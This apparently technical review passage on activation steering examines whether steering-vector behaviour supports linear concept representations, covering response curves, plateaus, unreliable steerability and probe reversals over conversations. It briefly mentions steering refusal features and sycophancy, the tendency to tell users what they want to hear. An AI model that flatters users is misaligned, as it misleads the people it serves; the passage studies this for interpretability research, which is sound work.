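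*sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports more success with a different decomposition method, which found several abstract features for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. Combinations of these features could steer the model. The same method extracted "truthful" features from steering vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best individual features responded most strongly to the correct option on 56.1% of questions in a general-knowledge test, on which the model itself scored 68.8%. That is a meaningful match, although Yu and colleagues would want to know whether the features respond to true answers or to likely ones.

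It is also unclear how well autoencoder features steer models. They did worse than simple baselines when Wu and colleagues introduced the AXBENCH benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark understated how well the features steer and that they can outperform those baselines. If so, the features are a more credible standard than they seemed, and a direction's failure to match them needs more explanation. But people or other language models also have to name each feature, usually from the inputs that activate it, and those names can be wrong in the same way as the names of steering vectors.

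The objections about offsets and signs don't apply to Shukla's finding that the gradient-trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the right features, because the angle between two directions depends on neither. A simpler explanation is that a small shift $v$ affects behaviour almost entirely through $v \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient, so training a vector on outputs constrains mainly that one number and leaves the vector's other dimensions almost free. For example, if $g = (1, 1)$, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect even though they are perpendicular. Training could therefore find a different vector that changes the same words even if the concept has a direction of its own.

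*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a similar split without using autoencoders. It studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers assemble these vectors from the outputs of attention heads selected for their effect on the task. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. They steered the model best on the format they came from, so their label should arguably include the format. Vectors from a largely separate set of heads, selected for representing the concept consistently, were more stable across formats.

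## How behaviour changes with the size of the shift

An experimenter who has found a concept direction, and has some reason to think it is labelled correctly, can add increasing multiples of it to the activations and plot the behaviour against the size of the shift. The curve may be straight or S-shaped, stay flat and then jump, or rise and then fall. At large enough shifts, the model usually produces nonsense text. The shape of the curve does not necessarily match the shape of the representation.

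### From a bent curve to a non-linear representation

The inference has more steps than it seems to have:

1. If a network represents a concept linearly at some layer, adding $\alpha v$ produces the activation that the network would have computed if the concept had been stronger and everything else the same.
2. The experimenter plots behaviour, however, and the non-linear later layers can bend that curve even if the activation moved along exactly the right line.
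3. A bent curve therefore counts against a linear representation only if nothing after the shift caused the bend.

Three things unrelated to how the network represents the concept can keep behaviour from changing in proportion to the shift. The first is normalisation. Most transformers rescale an activation before each layer uses it, so a growing shift increasingly replaces the rest of the activation instead of adding to it. The second is saturation, which flattens probabilities near 0 and 1 and can also affect hidden units. The third is that a large shift can produce an off-distribution activation, unlike any the later layers received in training. A linear representation implies nothing about behaviour under such a large shift, because the shift corresponds to a concept strength that doesn't occur. For example, no review is a hundred times as positive as an enthusiastic one.

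Even with all three excluded, the later layers may have learned a threshold because the task requires one, as in the earlier example where the log-odds began to rise only once a concept's strength passed 1.

A straight-line response is equally indirect evidence of how a network represents a concept. Suppose a network stores star ratings from 1 to 5 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 along a direction, and the later layers multiply the position by a fixed weight. The log-odds then change linearly with the size of the shift. But a shift of 3 raises the rating by a whole star at the bottom of the scale and by about a third of a star at the top, so the rating doesn't change linearly with the shift.

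### Straight in log-odds, S-shaped in probability

The log-odds have to change linearly with the size of the shift only if the shift comes after the last rescaling. A linear change after a shift in the middle of the network is therefore an empirical finding. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) reports something close to this.

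In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements. Each set of 1,000 questions tested for one persona, such as a psychopathic or a narcissistic one, which would answer "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half. The researchers could bring out the persona by putting up to 128 questions with the persona's answers into the prompt, or by adding a difference-of-means vector to the activations.

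Their model treats both as ways of changing a belief. In Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Examples in the prompt supply evidence, while steering changes the prior:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{no persona})} = b + a\alpha + cN^{k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, and $k$ is less than 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $c$ and $k$ to the measured answers. They derived the term $a\alpha$ by assuming a linear representation, in which a logistic probe along the steering direction gives the model's belief.

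The measured probabilities followed S-curves for shift sizes from −3 to 3 with three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 with the other two. Between −1 and 1, the probabilities changed roughly linearly. For shift sizes left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The fitted model also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona's answer to become the more probable one, with a correlation of 0.97.

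The most informative result is that the two terms add. The fit used one slope, $a$, for every number of examples, whereas later layers with a threshold would usually make the effect of a shift depend on what the prompt had already contributed. The S-shape is weaker evidence, because Bigelow and colleagues restricted the main analysis to shift sizes over which the behaviour kept moving in one direction, and because a smooth curve predicts left-out points well whenever most of them lie between fitted ones.

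They also fitted averages over many questions, which can hide the shape of the individual curves. If each question flips abruptly at its own shift size, and these sizes are spread around a typical value, the average is a smooth S-curve. Averaging can also make straight lines curve. For example, if two questions start with log-odds of −4 and 0, and both rise by 2 per unit of shift, their average probability goes from 0.26 to 0.50, 0.74, 0.94 and 0.99. The log-odds of that average rise by about 1.1 in the first unit and 1.9 in the fourth. Plotting the log-odds of single questions avoids this problem.

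An S-curve is consistent with a linear representation and well-behaved later layers, but also with a collection of sudden flips. It rules out a concept whose effect reverses within the tested range, but not a gently curved representation, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

### Rising and then falling

In the earlier example, the probability of "queen" rose and then fell because "woman" eventually overtook it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that the probability of nearly every word should rise and fall in this way.

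They study a simplified language model in which the activation goes straight to the logits and each concept has its own set of words. The steering vector is a difference of means. For a word $y$, let $M(y)$ be the average log-probability of $y$ in contexts with the concept minus the average in contexts without it. Steering then multiplies the probability of each word by $e^{\alpha M(y)}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

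$$P_\alpha(y) = \frac{P_0(y)\, e^{\alpha M(y)}}{\sum_{y'} P_0(y')\, e^{\alpha M(y')}}$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log P_\alpha(y) = M(y) - \overline{M}_\alpha$$

where $\overline{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. A word gains probability as long as its own $M$ is above this average. But steering keeps moving probability towards words with a high $M$, so the average climbs, and sooner or later it passes almost every word. Only the words with the very highest $M$ never fall. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, and the combined probability of the target words rises along an S-curve throughout.

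Everything in this model is linear up to the softmax, so a hump in one word's probability excludes almost nothing.

The researchers then steered eleven real models towards concepts such as joy and evil. They saw the humps even when they applied the shift in the middle layers, and at a shift size of 200 the most probable next words for "evil" included "horrifying" and "destruction". When they applied the shift at the final layer, the words that became most probable had extreme values of $M$, as the formula implies, but this generally wasn't true for the middle layers. The humps can therefore appear even when the theory predicts the wrong words, which is a reason not to take a matching shape as confirmation of the theory.

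The softmax can't produce a hump in the log-odds of two words, but normalisation can. For example, if the activation is $(10, 0)$, the concept direction is $(0, 1)$, the two words' output vectors differ by $(4, 3)$, and the model rescales the shifted activation to length 1 before computing the logits, then the log-odds rise and then fall as the shift grows.

| Shift size | Rescaled activation | Log-odds |
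|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| 7.5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 |
| 20 | (0.45, 0.89) | 4.5 |
| 100 | (0.10, 1.00) | 3.4 |

The concept and the rest of the prompt both favour the first word. Increasing the shift up to 7.5 strengthens the preference for that word. Beyond 7.5, the preference weakens because normalisation shrinks the prompt's contribution as the shift grows. The same rise and fall would also appear if the concept's values lay around a circle and the shift moved the activation past the value being measured, so the experimenter has to rule out normalisation before concluding that the values lie on a circle.

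### An average that cannot fall

Some linear accounts do rule out a reversal. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove a theorem of this kind for models that take in camera images and an instruction and output movements for a robot. The theorem concerns a physical quantity $\psi$ that depends on what the robot does next, such as the height of a mug after the next few movements. It makes two assumptions:

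- There is an exact linear probe. For every possible sequence of movements $u$, the resulting value of $\psi$ equals an inner product of the representation with a vector computed linearly from a fixed list of features of $u$, called its signature.
- The model chooses movements much as a softmax chooses words. The probability of $u$ is proportional to a fixed starting weight times the exponential of the inner product between the representation and the signature.

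Under these assumptions there is a direction, which may differ from one physical state to another, such that the expected value of $\psi$ never falls as the shift size grows. The reason is short. A shift of size $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each sequence by $e^{\alpha \psi(u)}$, and therefore

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\psi] = \text{Var}_\alpha(\psi) \ge 0$$

since a variance can't be negative. The average $\overline{M}_\alpha$ in the simplified language model climbs for the same reason.

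The theorem predicts the direction of change but not the shape of the curve. In a simulation that satisfied both assumptions exactly, with 671 candidate movements, the expected sideways position rose from 0 to 0.134 and 0.255 at shift sizes of 4 and 8, and levelled off at 0.688 at much larger shifts. By then the model was choosing almost only the most extreme movements, which left almost no variance. The curve can therefore flatten even when the representation is perfectly linear. If it turns downwards, at least one assumption is false, but the downturn does not show which one. Jeong and colleagues do not establish how much error in the probe the result tolerates.

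They also tested a real model, OpenVLA-OFT, whose final part turns activations into movements non-linearly. For each state, they computed the direction in which the probe's prediction rises fastest, taking that final part into account. Shifting the activations along this direction raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 tests. If the probe is accurate, such a direction should work almost by construction for tiny shifts, so the interesting result is that the rise continued over the whole tested range. Adding the probe's own direction instead had at most three quarters of the effect, and adding a direction for reading the current value often moved the quantity the wrong way.

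### Flat and then sudden

The relationship between the size of a shift and its effect is most clearly nonlinear for shifts in the early layers. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations in the second of GPT-2's twelve layers towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. When they started from the activation of a real text, the output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from a randomly generated activation, the output began to change immediately.

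Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved along the straight line between two real activations instead. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the activation after the first layer, at the last word, with mixtures of the two and measured how far the final activation moved. As the mixture shifted from one to the other, the final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate in a small model.

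With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper over the course of training. In untrained networks, the curves were close to straight. An untrained transformer has the same normalisation and the same kinds of non-linear units as a trained one, so these don't make plateaus by themselves. The network has to learn them. Nor does a single unit seem to be responsible, because hundreds or thousands of hidden units in the last layer switched sign along a path with only one jump. (Gemma was an exception in this study, although later work measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.)

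This seems to conflict with the smooth S-curves for personas, but the two experiments differ. The persona experiment moved activations along one concept direction and averaged over questions, while these paths lead from one whole prompt to another, and most start near the beginning of the network.

The response to a shift depends strongly on the layer where it is applied. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large and recorded the activations at every later layer. The curve was only slightly bent soon after the intervention, and each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. Intervening later in the network left fewer layers to do this and gave a gentler curve.

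Small effects can build up quickly across layers. In an invented example, a fraction describes how far an activation has moved from one endpoint to another, and each layer multiplies the log-odds of that fraction by 1.2. One layer turns 0.4 into 0.38 and 0.6 into 0.62, which would be hard to see on a plot. Ten layers turn 0.4 into 0.08 and 0.6 into 0.92, so the middle fifth of the original path accounts for about 85% of the change.

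To find the source of the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze parts of the network at their average output along the path. Freezing the attention parts changed little, but freezing the feed-forward parts removed the plateaus completely. This is partly expected, because without the feed-forward parts most of the shift passes along the residual stream, where layers only add. A version of the model without normalisation gave almost the same curves as the original, so plateaus don't require normalisation. It might still contribute to them in ordinary models, because this version was trained further after its normalisation was removed.

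The flat-then-sudden curve rules out the idea that every later layer passes on a shift in proportion to its size. It is compatible with a linear representation at the layer where the shift is made, and arguably even follows from one. In a comment on the first study, Lawrence Chan points out that a model that works well must give similar outputs for many slightly different inputs, so the output should be stable around any real activation. If the model also reads its concepts along particular directions, a random shift will hardly change any of the readings. Heimersheim agrees that this makes plateaus likely but replies that it doesn't explain how the network produces them.

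His own explanation is that overlapping concept directions cause small false readings, so a network that computes with these concepts needs to ignore weak readings and respond to strong ones. This would make its response flat for small shifts and steep for larger ones, even though every concept has its own direction.

### Comparing concept directions with random ones

If this explanation is right, a shift along a real concept direction should leave the plateau sooner than a shift that spreads over many readings, because it puts all of its strength into one.

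The first evidence for this didn't hold up well. Heimersheim and Mendel found that shifts towards other real activations took effect earlier than random shifts. But in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel Lee and Heimersheim (2024) concluded that the comparison was flawed because computing the directions involved subtracting the original activation. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post saying that this flaw might largely explain the result.

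Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid the problem by comparing directions with mixtures of the same directions. They first measure how large a shift along each of two directions has to be to leave the plateau. Then they shift along mixtures of the two. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the parts of the shift along each direction, in units of what that direction needs on its own, the plateau ends where

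$$s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} = 1$$

When the exponent $p$ is 2, only the total size of the shift matters, so a mixture works as well as a pure direction. When $p$ is larger, the network responds more to pure directions than to mixtures of them, so a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives the size an equal mixture needs as a multiple of the size a pure direction needs.

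| Directions (Gemma-2-9B) | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Equal mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a named concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 1.06 |
| Most active autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 1.04 |
| Trained to change later activations as much as possible | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 1.03 |
| Average differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1.01 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.01 |
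| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1.01 |

The concepts included gender, wealth, verb tense, and natural and programming languages. The fourth row is the strictest control because its directions also come from real activations and lack only a shared concept. The result for named concepts held in five other models and for shifts at later layers. When the researchers gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily to 2.

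The effect is consistent but small. A mixture of two concept directions needs a shift about 6% larger than a pure direction does, whereas in a network with fully independent thresholds it would need one 41% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher and that their directions only approximate the ones the network uses. In a toy network with known features, the exponent $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. Their explanation is plausible, though the toy network differs from a language model in many ways. A high exponent isn't enough to identify a concept, because in preliminary searches the directions that maximised it didn't otherwise behave like features.

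They also mention a rival explanation, in which ordinary activations lie on a curved surface and the later layers pull small departures back towards it. This would produce plateaus without any fixed concept directions. Earlier, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from autoencoder features don't have plateaus around them as real ones do. This may mean that directions alone miss something, but the features may also be inaccurate, or the assembly may have combined them in ways that ordinary text never does.

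If the error-correction account is right, these bent curves are evidence for concept directions, though an experimenter who treated every bend as a failure of linearity would count them as evidence against.

### Collapse into incoherent text

In the persona experiment, large enough shifts also made the probability of the persona's answer depart from the S-curve and move towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent belief linearly only within some subspace. They also note that extreme shifts move activations outside their ordinary region.

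Normalisation offers a simpler explanation for the value of 0.5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when $\alpha v$ is added at every position of a standard transformer and $\alpha$ grows without limit, the logits approach those of the rescaled vector $v$ alone. Each layer rescales its input, so what the layers add stays bounded while the shift keeps growing. In the limit, the output doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model says "yes" with some fixed probability $q$ whatever the question. It gives the persona's answer with probability $q$ on the half of the questions where that answer is "yes" and $1 - q$ on the other half, which averages 0.5. This doesn't explain why the breakdown began at different shift sizes for different personas, but it means the eventual collapse can happen without a non-linear representation.

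Text quality begins to suffer long before that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. In their simplified model, a small shift raises it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \alpha^2\, \overline{\text{Var}(M)}$$

where the bar denotes an average over contexts. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself because a fully trained model is already at the minimum, so a small step in either direction makes it worse. Real models showed the same U-shape near zero, and at large shifts the cross-entropy levelled off, as it should once the output no longer depends on the prompt. Even a perfectly linear concept therefore has some cost in quality from the start.

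A score can keep rising even as the responses get worse. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a model between conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, one of which concerned the tense of the answer. At a shift size of 5, one response passed the automatic check but, instead of answering the question, told the reader what "you have long since stopped" doing. Judged by the check alone, steering would have seemed to still work at this size.

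Increasing the shift sometimes makes the text incoherent before the concept has any effect. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) describes an informal test in which the author steered Gemma 3 models of several sizes towards saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer at moderate shift sizes, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The larger models may not represent the kind of bird along this direction. The author thinks it more likely that they recall the fact in several places across many layers, so a single vector can't override it.

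A flat curve, where behaviour doesn't change at any shift size, is equally ambiguous. Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini. They suggest that the model may represent the concept non-linearly, that the vector may be poor, or that the model may lack the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a straight direction approximates badly. This is possible, but it needs evidence from the activations as well as from the steering failures.

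### Experiments that could separate the causes

Each cause of a bend predicts something that an experimenter can check.

| Cause | What to do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Plot log-odds for single inputs | The curve straightens |
| Normalisation | Plot the response against the component along $v$ after rescaling | The curve straightens |
| Learned non-linear steps in later layers | Record the response at every layer after the shift | The curve is straight at first and bends gradually |
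| Off-distribution activations | Keep the component within the range of ordinary inputs | The bend disappears |
| Non-linear representation | Compare the shifted activation with the one for a text edited to change only the concept | They already differ at the layer of the shift, in a way that depends on the concept's strength |

The fourth test is easy to run, because an experimenter can set the component to values within its ordinary range and treat values outside that range as a separate experiment. This removes the most obvious problem, but the activation may still be unnatural, because the component's value may be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation.

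One can also draw a response curve without intervening, by sorting ordinary inputs by their component along $v$ and plotting the behaviour against it. If both this curve and the steered one stay flat up to the same point and then rise, the bend probably reflects how the network uses the concept, since it also appears without intervention. If only the steered curve bends, the intervention is the more likely cause. Ordinary inputs with a higher component also differ in other ways, so edited pairs of texts make a better comparison where they exist.

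The last row of the table is the hardest to establish because it requires inputs with several known strengths of the concept, such as reviews rated from one to five stars, and a difference that remains after trying other directions. The layer-by-layer recordings from GPT-2 Large come closest to the evidence needed for the third row, but they followed paths between whole prompts that differed in many features at once. Making the same recordings along a single well-tested direction, such as the one for sentiment, would provide more evidence about how the network represents that concept.

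## Whether one direction works for every input

Response curves usually show an average over many inputs, which can rise smoothly even if behaviour on a third of the inputs moves the wrong way. Such reversals may mean that the representation is not linear, because if features add and scale, the same vector contributes the same thing to every activation. They also have several other possible causes, most of which are compatible with a linear representation.

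### What a global direction predicts

Even if a network stores a concept along one direction, a shift along it can have a larger effect on some inputs than on others because of thresholds in later layers. The effect should change sign only if more of the concept promotes the behaviour on some inputs and suppresses it on others. This happens with the "mine" vector and the colour of a disc in Othello, because "mine" means black on one player's turn and white on the other's. There is no obvious reason to expect a sign change with film reviews, where a more positive activation should always favour "good".

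A direction can also work for only some inputs. It may depend on the context, as the directions for black discs depended on whether the move was odd or even. It may also depend on how strong the concept already is, if the concept's values lie along a curve. Suppose the values run from weakest to strongest around three quarters of a circle, and later layers respond to the nearest point on the curve. If an experimenter steers along the straight line from the weakest point to the strongest, a small shift moves an activation in the middle of the curve forwards at the full rate. The same shift has no effect on an activation a sixth of the way along, and it moves activations at the weakest and strongest points backwards at 71% of the full rate.

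When activations lie on a half circle or less, the same procedure never moves them backwards. The effect reverses only where the curve turns more than 90 degrees away from the steering vector. A gentler curve only makes the size of the effect vary.

### Inputs that move the opposite way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model had written most of the questions to test for traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each set, they computed a difference of means at the answer token and added multiples of it, from −1.5 to 1.5, to the activations of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the answer that shows the trait, plotted against the multiplier. They call the slope of this line "steerability"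 and call an input with a negative slope "anti-steerable".

Every trait had some anti-steerable inputs, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. A vector unrelated to the trait would also make about half of them anti-steerable. Tan and colleagues randomised which option showed the trait, so a vector that only favours the letter A, for example, would raise the trait's log-odds on half of the questions and lower them on the other half.

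The vector often seems to have picked up a preference for a particular answer as well as the trait. The slope often depended on whether the trait's answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", although randomising the answers should have prevented this. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the trait by 0.5 per unit and the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" by 1. The slope is then 1.5 where "Yes" shows the trait and −0.5 where "No" does. Half of the questions reverse and the slopes form two clusters, even though both effects are linear and the same on every input. Some of the datasets show this pattern. In others, these answer biases left most of the variation in slope unexplained.

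Many traits hardly responded to steering. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, add that this was true at every layer and strength, so a poor choice of layer isn't the reason. They think it plausible that non-linear representations explain some of the failures. Tan and colleagues also mention that the datasets may be too small or low in quality, and that what people call one behaviour may be several inside the model. Mostly the same datasets were hard to steer in both models, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

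### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun looked for predictors of these failures in the same Llama model, using 36 of the datasets and 250 pairs of answers per vector. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Two measurements on the training activations predicted how well a dataset would do:

- **Agreement:** the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences from which it was computed.
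- **Separation:** the distance between the two classes' averages along the steering vector, divided by the spread within the classes.

Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger effects and fewer reversals. Part of the link with effect size is arithmetic. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the resulting vector is shorter, and adding a given multiple of it changes the activations less. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and in the least steerable ones, more than four times as long. The link with reversals is more informative, because shortening a vector doesn't reverse its effect.

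Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Braun's thesis goes further and attributes the unreliability to non-linear representations. However, the differences between paired activations can agree poorly even when the concept is represented linearly, because two answers to a question differ in much besides the trait. If every difference were the same concept vector plus an unrelated vector 3.9 times as long, the differences would agree poorly and be about four times as long as the concept vector. But with 250 pairs, the unrelated parts would nearly cancel if they were independent, and the average difference would have a cosine of about 0.97 to the concept vector.

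Random noise of this kind would have little effect on the steering vector, so it can't be the full explanation either. Braun's own check supports this. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, so more data of the same sort would change the vector little.

Using a different type of data changed the vectors a lot. Braun built vectors from seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples, and the cosine similarities between vectors for the same trait ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No format was clearly better, and traits that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with all of them. But individual questions that responded well to one vector often responded poorly to another, and for some pairs of formats the responses were negatively correlated across questions. If a question reversed because of its position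 on a curve, we would expect it to reverse under most vectors that work on average. The disagreement between formats is perhaps the best evidence in the thesis that the vectors partly cause the reversals.

(Braun also reports that linear classifiers completely separated the two classes even in datasets that were hard to steer. That means little here, because each classifier was fitting 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the points used to fit it, whatever their labels.)

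Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\mu$ is the steering vector and the denominator adds up the variances within the two classes. It correlated with steerability at 0.76, though the length of the vector appears in the numerator, so some of this may again be arithmetic.

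To find out what the ratio measures, they generated artificial activations by adding a known concept direction to a random selection of others. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of other active features and −0.01 with the largest overlap between directions. This supports the idea that steering is unreliable because the direction is badly estimated. But the artificial concept was linear by construction, so the experiment couldn't have found a curved one.

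### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that better vectors would not solve the problem, because concepts overlap. A space with $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ perpendicular directions. A plane therefore cannot have three, whichever inner product is used, including the causal one. If a plane represents three properties that can change independently, such as the signs of a point's x, y and z coordinates, changing one property must affect another.

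The earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart makes this concrete. Those directions sum to zero, and therefore

$$W_1 = -W_2 - W_3$$

Adding a unit of the first concept produces the same activation as removing a unit of each of the other two. Fully independent control is therefore impossible once concepts outnumber dimensions. The interference may still be small, since the directions in a real network can be nearly perpendicular.

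The cylinder describes the surroundings of a single input:

1. Take the input's activation and another activation that leads to a fluent output expressing the target concept. The difference between them is the cylinder's axis.
2. Write the axis as a sum of concept contributions, and split each contribution into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel, because the total is the axis itself.
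3. Choose a plane from two perpendicular directions, one belonging to the target concept and one that captures most of the variation among the other concepts.
4. Split the steering vector into a part along the axis, a part in this plane and a remainder.

The steering vector's component along the axis drives the change, and the angle of its component in the plane determines whether the change helps. In some ranges of angles, called "sensitive sectors", the target concept outweighs the others and appears early, while elsewhere it appears late or not at all. Each input has its own axis and plane, so the same steering vector can fall inside a sensitive sector for one input and outside it for another.

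Gao and colleagues prove that the steering vector and the axis are enough to work out the size of the off-axis part, but not the sector. The example above shows why, since the axis $W_1$ could mean more of the first concept or less of the other two. A researcher who has the whole network, and not just those two vectors, can still run it and see what happens.

In this account, a vector's effect varies across inputs because the target concept must outweigh the others, which is an assumption about how outputs depend on activations. Overlap between concept directions isn't enough to cause the variation. If everything after the shift were linear, a vector would change the log-odds by the same amount on every input, however much the directions overlapped. The hypothesis is still a version of the linear one because each concept keeps a fixed direction.

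The researchers tested 100 concepts from AXBENCH on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama2-7B-Chat, and later repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B. To map the cylinder, they trained steering vectors for single prompts at 20 maximum lengths and used the main directions in which the vectors varied as the axis and the plane. The loss, which is low when the model produces a chosen target sentence, averaged about 39 on Gemma.

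| Range of the average loss | Trained directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Around the axis | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The angle has a larger effect than it does on a random cylinder, but only about a twelfth of the effect of position along the axis. That seems small for the quantity meant to explain why steering fails, although averaging over all distances from the axis may hide larger effects at greater distances. The initialization also partly determines the axis, because every training run started from a multiple of the same difference vector.

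In another test, the researchers gradually removed the off-axis part of ordinary steering vectors. As they removed more, they had to multiply the vector by a larger number before the concept appeared, and also before the text became incoherent. They had predicted both trends, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, and the shorter length alone could explain both.

If an input's difference vector determined its sensitive sector, two inputs with similar difference vectors should start to express the concept at similar shift sizes. But the correlation between these two similarities was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. So although agreement among difference vectors predicts how well steering works for a whole dataset, similarity between two inputs' vectors doesn't predict that they will respond alike. This could be because the sector can't be inferred from the axis, or because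 measurements of when a concept first appears are noisy.

### Combining two shifts

One can study overlap more directly by combining two steering vectors. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, their sum has a component of $1 + c$ along each.

*ORBIT* (2026), which proposes steering several traits at once by rotating activations, reports cosines of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic one. If the vectors have equal length, adding the first pair gives 0.55 times the intended strength along each direction, and adding the second gives 1.46 times. Addition predicts exactly this cancellation and amplification, but *ORBIT* describes sums of vectors as unstable because of it, and because a longer vector can dominate the total. Scaling the concise and expert vectors by about 1.8 would restore their intended strength.

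A real failure of additivity is whatever remains after allowing for overlap. Take four versions of a text, with neither concept, only the first, only the second, and both. If the concepts add, their activations satisfy

$$h_\text{both} - h_\text{first} - h_\text{second} + h_\text{neither} = 0$$

at any angle between the two directions. In practice one would compare the length of the leftover with that for unrelated small edits, since no edit changes a concept perfectly cleanly. This test doesn't involve the later layers at all. Repeating it with log-odds in place of activations does involve them, so if only the log-odds fail, later layers are combining the concepts non-linearly.

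Side effects can be checked in a similar way. If a side effect occurs because the direction overlaps with another linear readout, it should grow in proportion to the shift and, for a given shift, be the same on every input. A side effect that changes sign between inputs needs another explanation.

### Reversals during a conversation

A model can respond to the same question in opposite ways depending on what came before it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the incorrect answers moved to the "factual" side of the probe. Qwen3 14B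 showed the same reversal.

This might only mean that the probe had learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one. The researchers therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to distinguish true answers from false ones in both settings. It still failed in longer conversations. In one prewritten dialogue, the model makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while answers to general questions kept roughly their original order. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the activations switched with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model's activations reflect the role it is playing more than a change in its beliefs.

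For steering, they used a different direction, trained on activations from just before the answer to predict whether the true answer was "yes". Without any earlier conversation, adding this direction made "yes" more likely, as intended. After the chakras conversation, it made "no" more likely for questions on that topic. After a conversation about consciousness, it still made "yes" more likely.

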